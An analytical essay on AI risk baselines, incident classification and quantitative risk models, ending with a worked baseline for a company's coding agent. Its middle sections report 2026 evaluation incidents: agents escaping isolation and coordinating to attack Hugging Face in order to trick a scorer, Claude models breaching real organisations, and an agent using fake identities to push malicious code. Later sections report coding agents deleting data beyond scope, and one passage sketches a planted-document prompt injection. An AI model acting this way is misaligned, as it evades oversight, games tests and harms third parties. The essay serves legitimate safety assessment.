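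A misconfigured permission can last for months, so how often it happens is a poor measure of the danger. If someone gives the coding agent too much access and nobody notices for 90 days, the agent will complete about 490,000 tasks with that access. The company should record how long each mistake lasted as well as how many there were.

An agent that acts outside its authorised scope differs from the other five events because the safeguards against it may not fail independently. Suppose the coding agent cannot open a file, finds an employee's password in an old script and uses it. The agent has got around one safeguard while still working on its assigned task, and it may keep looking for ways around others. The company should therefore investigate even a contained case as if the next safeguard had failed too.

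Nobody has a reliable frequency for this kind of event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an earlier report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The count shows that such events happen, but calculating their frequency would also require the number of tasks.

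### Attackers who adapt

The table treats jailbreaks as occurring at a steady rate, which is reasonable for customers who try a phrase they saw online but not for someone who wants to rob the bank. Suppose 1 in 1,000 attempts has succeeded in the past. An attacker who can make 3,000 independent attempts at that rate has about a 95% chance of at least one success. A real attacker would also learn from each refusal, so later attempts would probably be better. If the attacker then published a method that worked half the time, the historical rate would be too low by a factor of 500.

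The U.S. Department of Energy's 2002 guidance on accidents has an attachment on sabotage and terrorism. The guidance does not count "intentional destructive acts" as accidents, because it attributes accidents to equipment malfunction, human error or natural phenomena. It says that the number of possible attacks is limitless and that their likelihood is "unknowable". Analysts therefore have no frequency to compare with the document's cutoffs.

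The department estimates the consequences of an attack without estimating its likelihood. A fire or explosion releases radioactive material in much the same way whether or not somebody caused it on purpose, so analysts can often reuse their results for a severe accident. In some past assessments the accident was at least as bad as the attack, but in others the attack was worse.

Sabotage can cause far more harm than an accident. In the attachment's sample text on transporting nuclear waste, the worst reasonably foreseeable accident would cause an estimated five cancer deaths if the waste travelled by rail and one if it travelled by truck, while sabotage of a cask in a large city could cause about 50. These figures are not strictly comparable because the sabotage estimate uses very pessimistic assumptions, but a saboteur can choose where to attack.

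The 2002 guidance said only that assessments "could" discuss intentional destructive acts when they were reasonably foreseeable. The Department of Energy's *Need to Consider Intentional Destructive Acts in NEPA Documents* (2006) told staff to consider them explicitly in every environmental assessment and impact statement, including those for non-nuclear projects.

AI companies could adopt most of this approach by including attempted misuse in the baseline as a certainty, assuming that some attempt succeeds, and asking what the attacker could then do. An attacker who controls the bank's agent can use the same permissions that the agent might misuse by mistake, so the accident analysis is a good starting point. But it may understate the harm, because an attacker might try to block thousands of customers' cards on the day before a holiday, while a mistaken agent might block only one.

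Even without likelihoods, the bank can choose among limitless attacks. It can group them by the access they would give the attacker, much as the department groups attacks by physical effect, and start with the groups that could do the most damage. It can also consider how much skill and time an attack requires, provided it reassesses this when better tools appear. It should not drop an attack because its log contains no examples. The department similarly wanted safeguards at its own sites to keep changing as threats changed.

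### The attack on Hugging Face

Three organisations disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had targeted real systems or people during cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, agents try to break into practice targets so assessors can judge how much the models could help a criminal. Although a test is not a public deployment, it has an as-planned scenario, and in each case part of that scenario did not match reality.

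The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face in July.

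OpenAI had assumed that the runs were isolated, so each one looked like a separate, limited risk. If 1,200 agents work alone, a dangerous discovery by one affects only its own run, but if they can share messages, it can affect hundreds of runs.

OpenAI's plan also included no safe way to end a run when an agent's task was impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident, 93% were among those 198. METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked, so that agents could trick it into passing them.

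The isolation had shown earlier signs of failing. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company failed to act on several such warnings. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared software service. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant. The agents had restored the board by 8 July.

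An event classed as a service outage is over when the service works again. If OpenAI had instead classed this event as agents acting outside their authorised scope, it would have had to check whether any of its agents were still isolated before restarting the tests. METR's review did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier signs, so the evidence for this part comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI already had monitors that read what its models write while they reason, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it reached that conclusion after studying the attack, so the estimate may be too favourable. OpenAI also found that its models can be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.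 It is therefore hard to judge from the attack how often ChatGPT would do the same, or from ChatGPT's record whether the tests were safe.

### A test environment with live internet access

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The usual filters and monitoring against misuse were off, though the models had their safety training.

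The false assumption was that the test machines had no internet access. An outside company, Irregular, provided the environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. Neither company noticed the misconfigured permission between April, when the first incident happened, and late July. The problem may have affected more than one developer, since Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models reached the internet through a similar misconfiguration at Irregular.

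An inaccurate baseline usually misleads the people who wrote it, and here it also misled the agent. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The false prompt supports this view, but the models behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way to rejecting it. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these three cases because they were not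 a controlled comparison.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic says Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, but it does not say how many had an open connection. The rate among runs with an open connection could be much higher.

### Ten runs out of 122

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI deliberately left the internet connection open. It also switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it.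 The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten out of 122 is about 8%. If that rate applied to the coding agent's 2 million tasks a year, the company would face about 164,000 such episodes, which would be hard to miss. The figure is not a deployment rate, for several reasons:

- The public cannot use these models with the classifiers off.
- The task was to break into something, and errors in some prompts made the agent believe it could succeed only by going out of scope.
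- Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. With a different mix of models, the overall percentage would have changed.
- The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

The result is not an upper limit on the deployment rate either. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The runs are good evidence that this scenario belongs on a list of departures, but they provide little basis for estimating how often it occurs in deployment.

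AISI made a false assumption about how the agents would use the internet access it had deliberately given them. It expected them to download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not clearly been necessary before. The entry "internet access: yes" was accurate but as loose as "access to account systems as needed" would be for the bank.

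Under the suggested classification, the attacks on Hugging Face and on the three organisations in Anthropic's report were accidents. AISI's case is harder to classify because it seems to have caused no serious harm. However, an off-normal event is one that the system itself should withstand, and here the person who refused the code was a stranger who did not know there was a test. AISI acknowledges that the margin was sometimes narrow. It would be safer to treat the case as an accident that somebody else prevented.

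### What counts as an incident

Official definitions of an incident depend mainly on harm. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

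The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an "AI incident" as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, serious or not. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD also runs an online monitor that sorts news reports into these categories. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) labels the Anthropic case an incident because the harm had already happened. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

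The table applies both sets of definitions to some of the events above. Several of the answers are open to argument.

| Event | Serious incident under the AI Act? | OECD category |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a jailbreak | No | Probably neither |
| The monitor is off for 20 minutes and nothing happens | No | Possibly a hazard |
| An agent has too much access but has not used it | No | Probably a hazard |
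| A maintainer refuses an agent's malicious code | Probably not | Hazard |
| An agent's malicious code runs on 15 real systems | Only if the damage is serious or breaches rights | Incident |
| The bank's agent misstates a fee, costing each of 100,000 customers $2 | Unclear | Incident |

The AI Act's definition leaves out most off-normal events, because they cause no serious harm. Its exclusion for research and testing before a system reaches the market could also keep out cases like OpenAI's, where the main model was never intended for release. These limits are reasonable for a legal duty to report, since regulators could not read about every outage, but they would be bad rules for a company's own records.

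The OECD's "hazard" category covers much more, but people can disagree about what is plausible. Under both sets of definitions, luck can also determine which category a departure falls into. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code and it had damaged other people's computers, the hazard would have become an incident, even though the agent and its test environment would have been the same.

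The bank should therefore log departures from its baseline whether or not anyone was harmed. Each entry should record which safeguard stopped the event, whether it belonged to the bank, and how many conversations took place under the same conditions. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its most severe monitoring alerts. Staff who receive such an alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

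## How current AI risk assessments set baselines and likelihoods

Developers need to estimate what could go wrong before they release a model, so a log of past departures is not enough. The EU AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks providers of the most advanced models to carry out both modelling and estimation of systemic risks. Roughly, modelling means working out the steps by which a model could lead to large-scale harm, and estimation means judging how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code's systemic risks are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over an AI system, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

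The Code requires "state of the art" methods but does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have not agreed on a definition either. Developers can therefore choose their own baselines and cutoffs, and may not notice they are doing so. California's law on advanced AI does set one cutoff, based on harm rather than probability. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, developers must assess any risk that might plausibly contribute to a disaster with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This keeps rare disasters in the assessment but leaves out an accident that would kill 40 people, however likely it is.

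Developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as help a novice write malicious software. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that a capability is only a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the target defends itself.

### Likelihood bands for AI

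*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the AI system and traces how it could harm society. The paper divides the system's "aspects" into four categories: capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as biochemistry; affordances, such as internet access; and impact domains, the parts of society harm could reach.

Assessors take each aspect in turn, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm would become possible if that one reached its highest plausible level. For the coding agent's permissions, they would keep its skill the same and imagine the widest access it might receive. They look for harm from competence as well as incompetence, because a list of failures would miss the harm a system can cause by doing its job well.

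The assessors then trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. Suppose an AI agent can add outside documents to its company's knowledge base. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The agent retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions, and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors can work forwards along this path or backwards from the leak, as Kaplan recommended.

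The method has no as-planned scenario. The nearest equivalent is a form on which assessors record the system's version, the period the assessment covers, and "system-level assumptions" about its surroundings, uses and safeguards. One sample entry is that the system "has no direct internet access". In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrongly assumed this about their test environments. Assessors would do well to treat every entry as something that could fail, and to write a scenario for each failure.

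For each scenario, assessors choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, from LL-8 down to LL-0. The table uses deaths as the measure of severity, though assessors can also use money, lost jobs or environmental damage. Each cell gives the resulting risk level, from 0 to 9.

| Likelihood level | Probability | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
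|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 to 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
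| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | Less than 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The likelihood below which a scenario scores zero falls as the harm rises. The cutoff is 1 in 100,000 for a scenario that would kill fewer than 20 people, and 1 in a million for one that would kill 20 to 700. Deadlier scenarios keep a nonzero score down to 1 in 100 million or lower. This is close to setting the cutoff by dividing a constant by the number of deaths, and much better than using a single cutoff for every scenario. Scenarios that score zero remain in the assessors' log.

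None of the bands covers probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. Suppose an assessor gives a disaster that would kill 500 million people a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The disaster scores 6 if they round up to LL-1 and nothing if they round down to LL-0. Rounding up seems closer to what Wisakanto and colleagues intend, because their example for LL-0 is a perpetual motion machine. Neither tests nor estimates could support a probability as low as LL-0 requires, so it is best kept for physically impossible events, such as an agent deleting a disconnected disk.

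Assessors could also mistake the probability per task for the probability over the whole assessment period. They are supposed to estimate the probability over the whole period, but a note on the likelihood table explains the odds "per attempt", and its examples include poker hands and coin flips. Suppose the coding agent has a one-in-a-million chance per task of making a mistake that costs $10 million, the lowest severity level. An assessor who uses the probability per task would score the scenario 0. Over a year of 2 million tasks, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 86%, which is LL-8 and scores 4.

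The summary at the end reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, not their total. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this so that averaging would not hide the worst scenario, but assessors can still understate a risk by splitting it into separate scenarios. For example, if a burst at any of the 50 chemical tanks would kill 20 people, and each tank has a 5 × 10⁻⁷ probability of bursting in a given year, then each tank scores 0 when assessed separately. The single scenario "a tank bursts" has a yearly probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and scores 2.

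Assessors cannot trace every pathway, so they first choose the ones that look most severe, using their own judgment and published threat models. Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that people find it hard to tell one very low probability from another. This matters less in their table for the worst harms, where an error of one likelihood band changes the score by at most one, except at the drop to LL-0.

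### From attackers to yearly damage

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, use narrower scenarios and ask for actual numbers. For deliberate misuse, they multiply four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Little or no AI | With an AI model | Increase |
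|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 20% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 20% |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $32.4 million | 224% |

No factor rises by more than half, but the total more than triples. A developer that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

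The left-hand column shows the counterfactual baseline. Murray and colleagues estimate it from past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and ask an expert to review it. To check that one expert was paying attention, they gave him 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that he was paying attention, but it does not show that the other nine estimates were right.

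This kind of baseline works for ransomware, which existed long before language models, but not for an AI system that escapes human control. That scenario has no historical rate to consult, and it cannot occur without AI, so all of its risk is added risk.

The researchers estimate the right-hand column using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts a question such as, "If this is the hardest task the model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with access to it to succeed at this step?" The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

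A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers by repeating a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each round, it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After thousands of rounds, the results show how much the yearly harm could vary given what the experts believe. Drawing all the values in a round from one expert is sensible because an expert who expects more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often, and mixing different experts' answers would lose that connection.

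### Scenarios and causes set to zero

This method has no stated probability cutoff, but several of its steps have the same effect, especially the first. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possible scenarios, and the researchers keep only a small set. They drop combinations that look unrealistic, such as an amateur hacker attacking a well-guarded military target, and prefer those with a record of past attacks. They include some novel elements but admit a bias towards past attacks. They think this may be justified for a forecast of the next 12 months, because novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk over that period. That is plausible for an average year of crime, but TEPCO also relied on the historical record when it set aside the larger tsunami.

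Within each scenario, analysts often add a "leak term" for routes they have not modelled, which plays the same role as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which treats unlisted routes as impossible. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by deceiving an employee, which works 10% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 5% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. A leak term of 5% would raise that to about 19%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that quantitative methods are only as valid as their assumptions.

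To save the experts' time, the researchers also do not estimate AI's effect on steps in a cyberattack that already succeed more than 85% of the time. Each step's success rate has little room to rise, but if an attack consisted of five such steps and AI raised all of them from 85% to 100%, its overall chance of success would go from 44% to 100%. An assessor could quickly rule out this extreme case by setting all the skipped steps to 100% and checking whether the overall estimate changes much.

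The simulation also handles tail harms poorly, because the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average damage per attack, not how much damage varies between attacks. If they put the average between $300,000 and $800,000, no round of the simulation will contain an attack that costs $10 billion. Murray and colleagues say that the method probably underestimates total risk when losses have a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling such risks separately. Without separate modelling, an estimate such as "there is a 5% chance that damage exceeds $1 billion" is less trustworthy than the simulation's average.

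### Nine experts and nine risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the best AI systems then available than when they used little or no AI. The estimate was significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. Neither novices nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and each of the four factors contributed to the increase in some scenarios.

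Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine models. They agreed more closely on the probability that a step would succeed than on the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no such limit. Their answers also diverged more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The disagreement was therefore greatest for the most capable systems, which developers most need to assess before release.

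To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had language models play cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but often gave much lower figures for the increase in attackers, attempts and damage, so their estimates of total risk were lower. Their ranges were also narrower, especially for highly capable AI, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate. In an earlier comparison with two groups of human experts, the simulated estimates closely matched only one group's, so it is unclear which group's estimates they should match.

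The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see where they disagree, which is hard when risks are described with words like "significant". That is a good reason to publish them, but a company that compared them with a strict risk limit would be ignoring the researchers' advice.

### Added risk compared with what?

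Measuring added risk avoids holding a developer responsible for all the damage done by ransomware gangs, which would exist without AI. It also helps the developer decide whether to release a model. If criminals can already get the same help from a free model, withholding a new one prevents little harm and denies everyone else its benefits.

The argument about the free model, however, uses a different baseline. It compares a new release with whatever is already on the market, whereas Murray and colleagues compare AI-assisted attacks with attacks that use little or no AI. The developer's phrase quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, "meaningfully increase risk of severe harm", fits either comparison on its own, and the choice between them can decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

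Suppose developers may release any model that adds less than 25% to the risk from models already available. Five models come out one after another, and each adds 20%.

| Latest release | Expected yearly harm | Increase over the previous row | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | – | – |
| First model | $12 million | 20% | 20% |
| Second model | $14.4 million | 20% | 44% |
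| Third model | $17.3 million | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth model | $20.7 million | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth model | $24.9 million | 20% | 149% |

Every release passes, but the harm more than doubles because the baseline rises with each release. This happens without anyone breaking the rule or miscalculating. Similarly, the coding agent's company could keep updating its description of a normal code review until four minutes seemed enough.

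The comparison can also leave risk entirely uncounted. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can point out that criminals could use the other's model instead. Each would then measure its own added risk as roughly zero, even if the two models together doubled the number of successful attacks.

A developer could reply that it controls only its own releases, and that withholding the fifth model would not prevent the harm from the first four. This is true if the earlier models stay available and are just as useful to criminals. But a company can withdraw a model it hosts or add safeguards to it, so the comparison should not assume that today's market is permanent. The reply also does not apply to a regulator, who can set rules for all five companies and could instead limit the total harm, say to $15 million a year. The first two models would pass, and the third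 would need safeguards that reduced its effect.

Assessors can avoid most of the confusion by reporting the increase in risk over a fixed baseline as well as over the current market. Wisakanto and colleagues go further and estimate absolute risk, which does not depend on what competitors have released but may include crimes that would have happened anyway.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to maintain as AI becomes part of everyday work, including criminals' work, because there are fewer new records of attacks in which nobody used it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to estimate added risk only by recruiting people for "uplift studies", which compare how well participants perform a task with and without AI. Researchers would still have to decide what the comparison group may use, such as no AI at all or last year's models. Participants who have relied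 on AI for years may also do worse without it than people did before it existed, which would make the added risk look larger than it is.

### What experts still dispute

Jackson and colleagues base their 2026 paper on a workshop with 22 experts and on their own later analysis. Murray and Wisakanto are co-authors, so some of the doubts it raises concern their own methods.

Current estimates may be only lower bounds. If assessors model nine scenarios out of hundreds, the total leaves out the rest, and there is no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. A lower bound can still help a company decide which safeguard to buy if the omitted scenarios would not change how the safeguards rank, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough. If a regulator's limit were $30 million a year and the nine scenarios came to $25 million, the company would have learned very little about whether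 it was under the limit.

Adding detail to each scenario may not help. Most current risk models assume that their factors are independent, but a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for these dependencies takes a lot of information, because 5 factors have 10 possible pairs and 10 factors have 45. Participants doubted that the available data could support models this complex. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several simpler models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of yearly damage but all rank the same safeguard first, the company can buy that safeguard without deciding which estimate is right.

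Researchers cannot check estimates of catastrophic risk against experience, because the catastrophes have not happened, but they can test some of the assumptions behind the estimates. For example, if a risk model includes the assumption that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack, researchers can test that figure with an uplift study. They should record the model's estimate before they see the study's result, because otherwise they may adjust one to fit the other. A match would support the estimate for that step but not for the rest of the attack.

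Using language models as experts is more contentious. It is cheap, and few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. But the estimates then come from the same kind of system that the assessors are evaluating, and a more capable model might detect the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Policymakers may also trust such estimates less than human ones, even if they are equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues favour combining model estimates with human oversight, which seems reasonable as long as the humans make their own estimates first.

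Participants broadly agreed that assessors should revise a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. To make this possible, Jackson and colleagues propose keeping a list of every assumption, the evidence for it and the assessors' confidence in it. Assessors would then review the affected estimates when a more capable AI model or a new kind of attack appears, or when an assumption fails. For a coding agent, they would review the entry "the monitor's outages end within 30 minutes" after the first 40-minute outage.

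## A worked baseline for an AI coding agent

A 40-minute monitor outage can prompt a review only if someone has written down that outages should end within 30 minutes. For the coding agent, that limit is one part of a longer baseline, which the company could write and use in six steps. The procedure combines methods from nuclear safety, reliability engineering and AI evaluation, but no standard prescribes it. All the company's figures are illustrative.

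### Step 1: Write the operating envelope

The company starts from baseline B, which describes the monitor it really has, and adds the users, inputs and versions that B left out.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Users | 4,000 of the company's own engineers; no contractors or customers |
| Inputs | A written request, the company's code and its internal documents; no web pages |
| Permissions | Edit code in the assigned project; change only the databases that the request names; no access to backups |
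| Safeguards | A monitor checks every command; if it fails, the agent can read but not change files for up to 30 minutes, then stops |
| Recovery | Daily online backups, and a weekly copy on a disconnected disk |
| Oversight | An engineer reviews every change; engineers catch at least 90% of planted faults |
| Volume | 2 million tasks a year |
| Versions | Named versions of the model, its instructions, the agent's software and the monitor |

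Baseline B counted some missed commands as normal. The new version drops that allowance, so any forbidden command that runs is a departure.

The oversight entry gives a catch rate because an approval rate is hard to interpret. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. That could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless or that people have stopped reading them.

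The envelope limits what the agent may do, but the company also needs to know how often the agent does each kind of task. Reliability engineers record this in an operational profile, which *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines as a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Its original purpose, according to *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996), was to make tests as realistic as possible. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) uses the term in a broader sense that is close to a baseline, covering the conditions, inputs and performance that engineers expect in normal and abnormal operation.

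In the narrower sense, the company's profile might be 99% writing code, tests and settings, and 1% deleting or moving data. That 1% is 20,000 tasks a year, and most of the severe scenarios start with one of them.

### Step 2: List the harms of normal operation

Suppose 2% of the agent's changes contain a fault and engineers catch 90% of these. About 4,000 faulty changes a year then reach the live software, even when every safeguard works as described. If the engineers would have shipped 3,500 faulty changes a year doing the same work themselves, the agent adds 500.

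The company should measure the 3,500 before it deploys the agent, because few engineers may still work without one afterwards. Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, a planning tool for electricity grid operators, similarly has operators measure their current performance before they adopt AI. It calls these measurements "baselines", although they are counterfactual baselines rather than descriptions of how the AI should run.

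The monitor also does some harm. If it wrongly blocks 0.5% of tasks and each block wastes six minutes, engineers lose 1,000 hours a year and have a reason to ask for a looser monitor. A third entry is the gradual loss of engineers' knowledge of the software, which the company can track with the repair test it runs every six months.

Each entry needs a limit. For example, the company might accept 4,000 missed faults a year in exchange for faster work, and treat more than 5,000 a year as off-normal.

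### Step 3: Classify the departures

| Event | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes "clean up the old environment" without naming it | Normal | People write vague requests, so the plan requires the agent to ask which one |
| A reviewer rejects a faulty change | Normal | The review exists for this, and the fault rate is within its limit |
| The monitor goes offline for 20 minutes and the agent becomes read-only | Off-normal | The company planned the response but not the outage |
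| The agent deletes the wrong test environment, and engineers rebuild it in an hour | Off-normal | The agent left its scope, but the damage was small and reversible |
| The agent deletes an old file that held the only copy of the passwords for live services | Accident | Nobody can restore the file, and the services may stop |
| The agent deletes live customer records and the online backups | Accident | The disconnected copy is up to a week old, so customers lose recent data |

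The vague request could lead to a disaster, but it is as foreseeable as the investment questions at the bank, so it belongs in the plan. Ji and colleagues tested how agents respond to such requests. They wrote 69 kinds of maintenance task, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, and worded each one in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, the target and the possible damage, while the files and the correct action stayed the same.

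In runs where the agents acted, they crossed at least one boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. They changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-object errors. The agents were almost as willing to act when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system. Most of the requests were vague by design and the agents ran without asking for confirmation, so these are not rates for ordinary work. The results still suggest that the company should not rely on the agent to notice danger. A rule in the monitor could block any deletion whose target does not appear in the request.

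Both accidents resemble behaviour seen in tests or real use. In a test described in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four agents received the same casual request to tidy a folder. It contained two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some live passwords. Three of the agents deleted the password file. The last row of the table is similar to a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that car rental businesses relied on for software. According to Ji and colleagues, an agent reportedly deleted the live database and its backups while working on a task in a test environment.

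### Step 4: Convert rates into exposure

Suppose the company runs 3,000 tests and sees no out-of-scope action. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 per task, or up to 2,000 such actions a year. To show that there would be at most one a year, the company would need about 6 million representative runs with no out-of-scope action.

Musa and Ackerman choose test cases in proportion to the operational profile. Under this method, only about 30 of the 3,000 runs would involve deleting or moving data. Even if all 30 had no failures, the failure rate could still be about 10%, or 2,000 out-of-scope actions a year in the tasks where such actions could do the most damage.

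The company could use half its runs for these tasks instead. Their upper limit would fall to 40 a year, while the limit for all other tasks would double to about 4,000. This is probably worthwhile because a stray edit to a code file is usually easy to undo. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that testers may run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in practice, as long as they correct for this when they estimate the overall rate.

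The test requests also have to resemble real ones. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. The agent never acted out of scope when the prompt included this statement, but did so at a rate of 17.1% when it was missing. If that rate applied to the company's 20,000 data tasks, there would be about 3,400 out-of-scope actions a year, more than the supposed upper limit of 2,000. This is not a forecast, because the researchers built the scenarios to tempt an agent to overstep. But if all 3,000 of the company's test prompts spelled out the limits and its engineers seldom do, the clean result would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in their work.

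Repeating the same few tests adds less evidence than running the same number of different tests. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models extract official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs. Estimates of its failure probability ranged from 0.05% to 3.6%, depending on the statistical assumptions. When the researchers counted each chemical once instead of every run, the upper end rose to about 34%.

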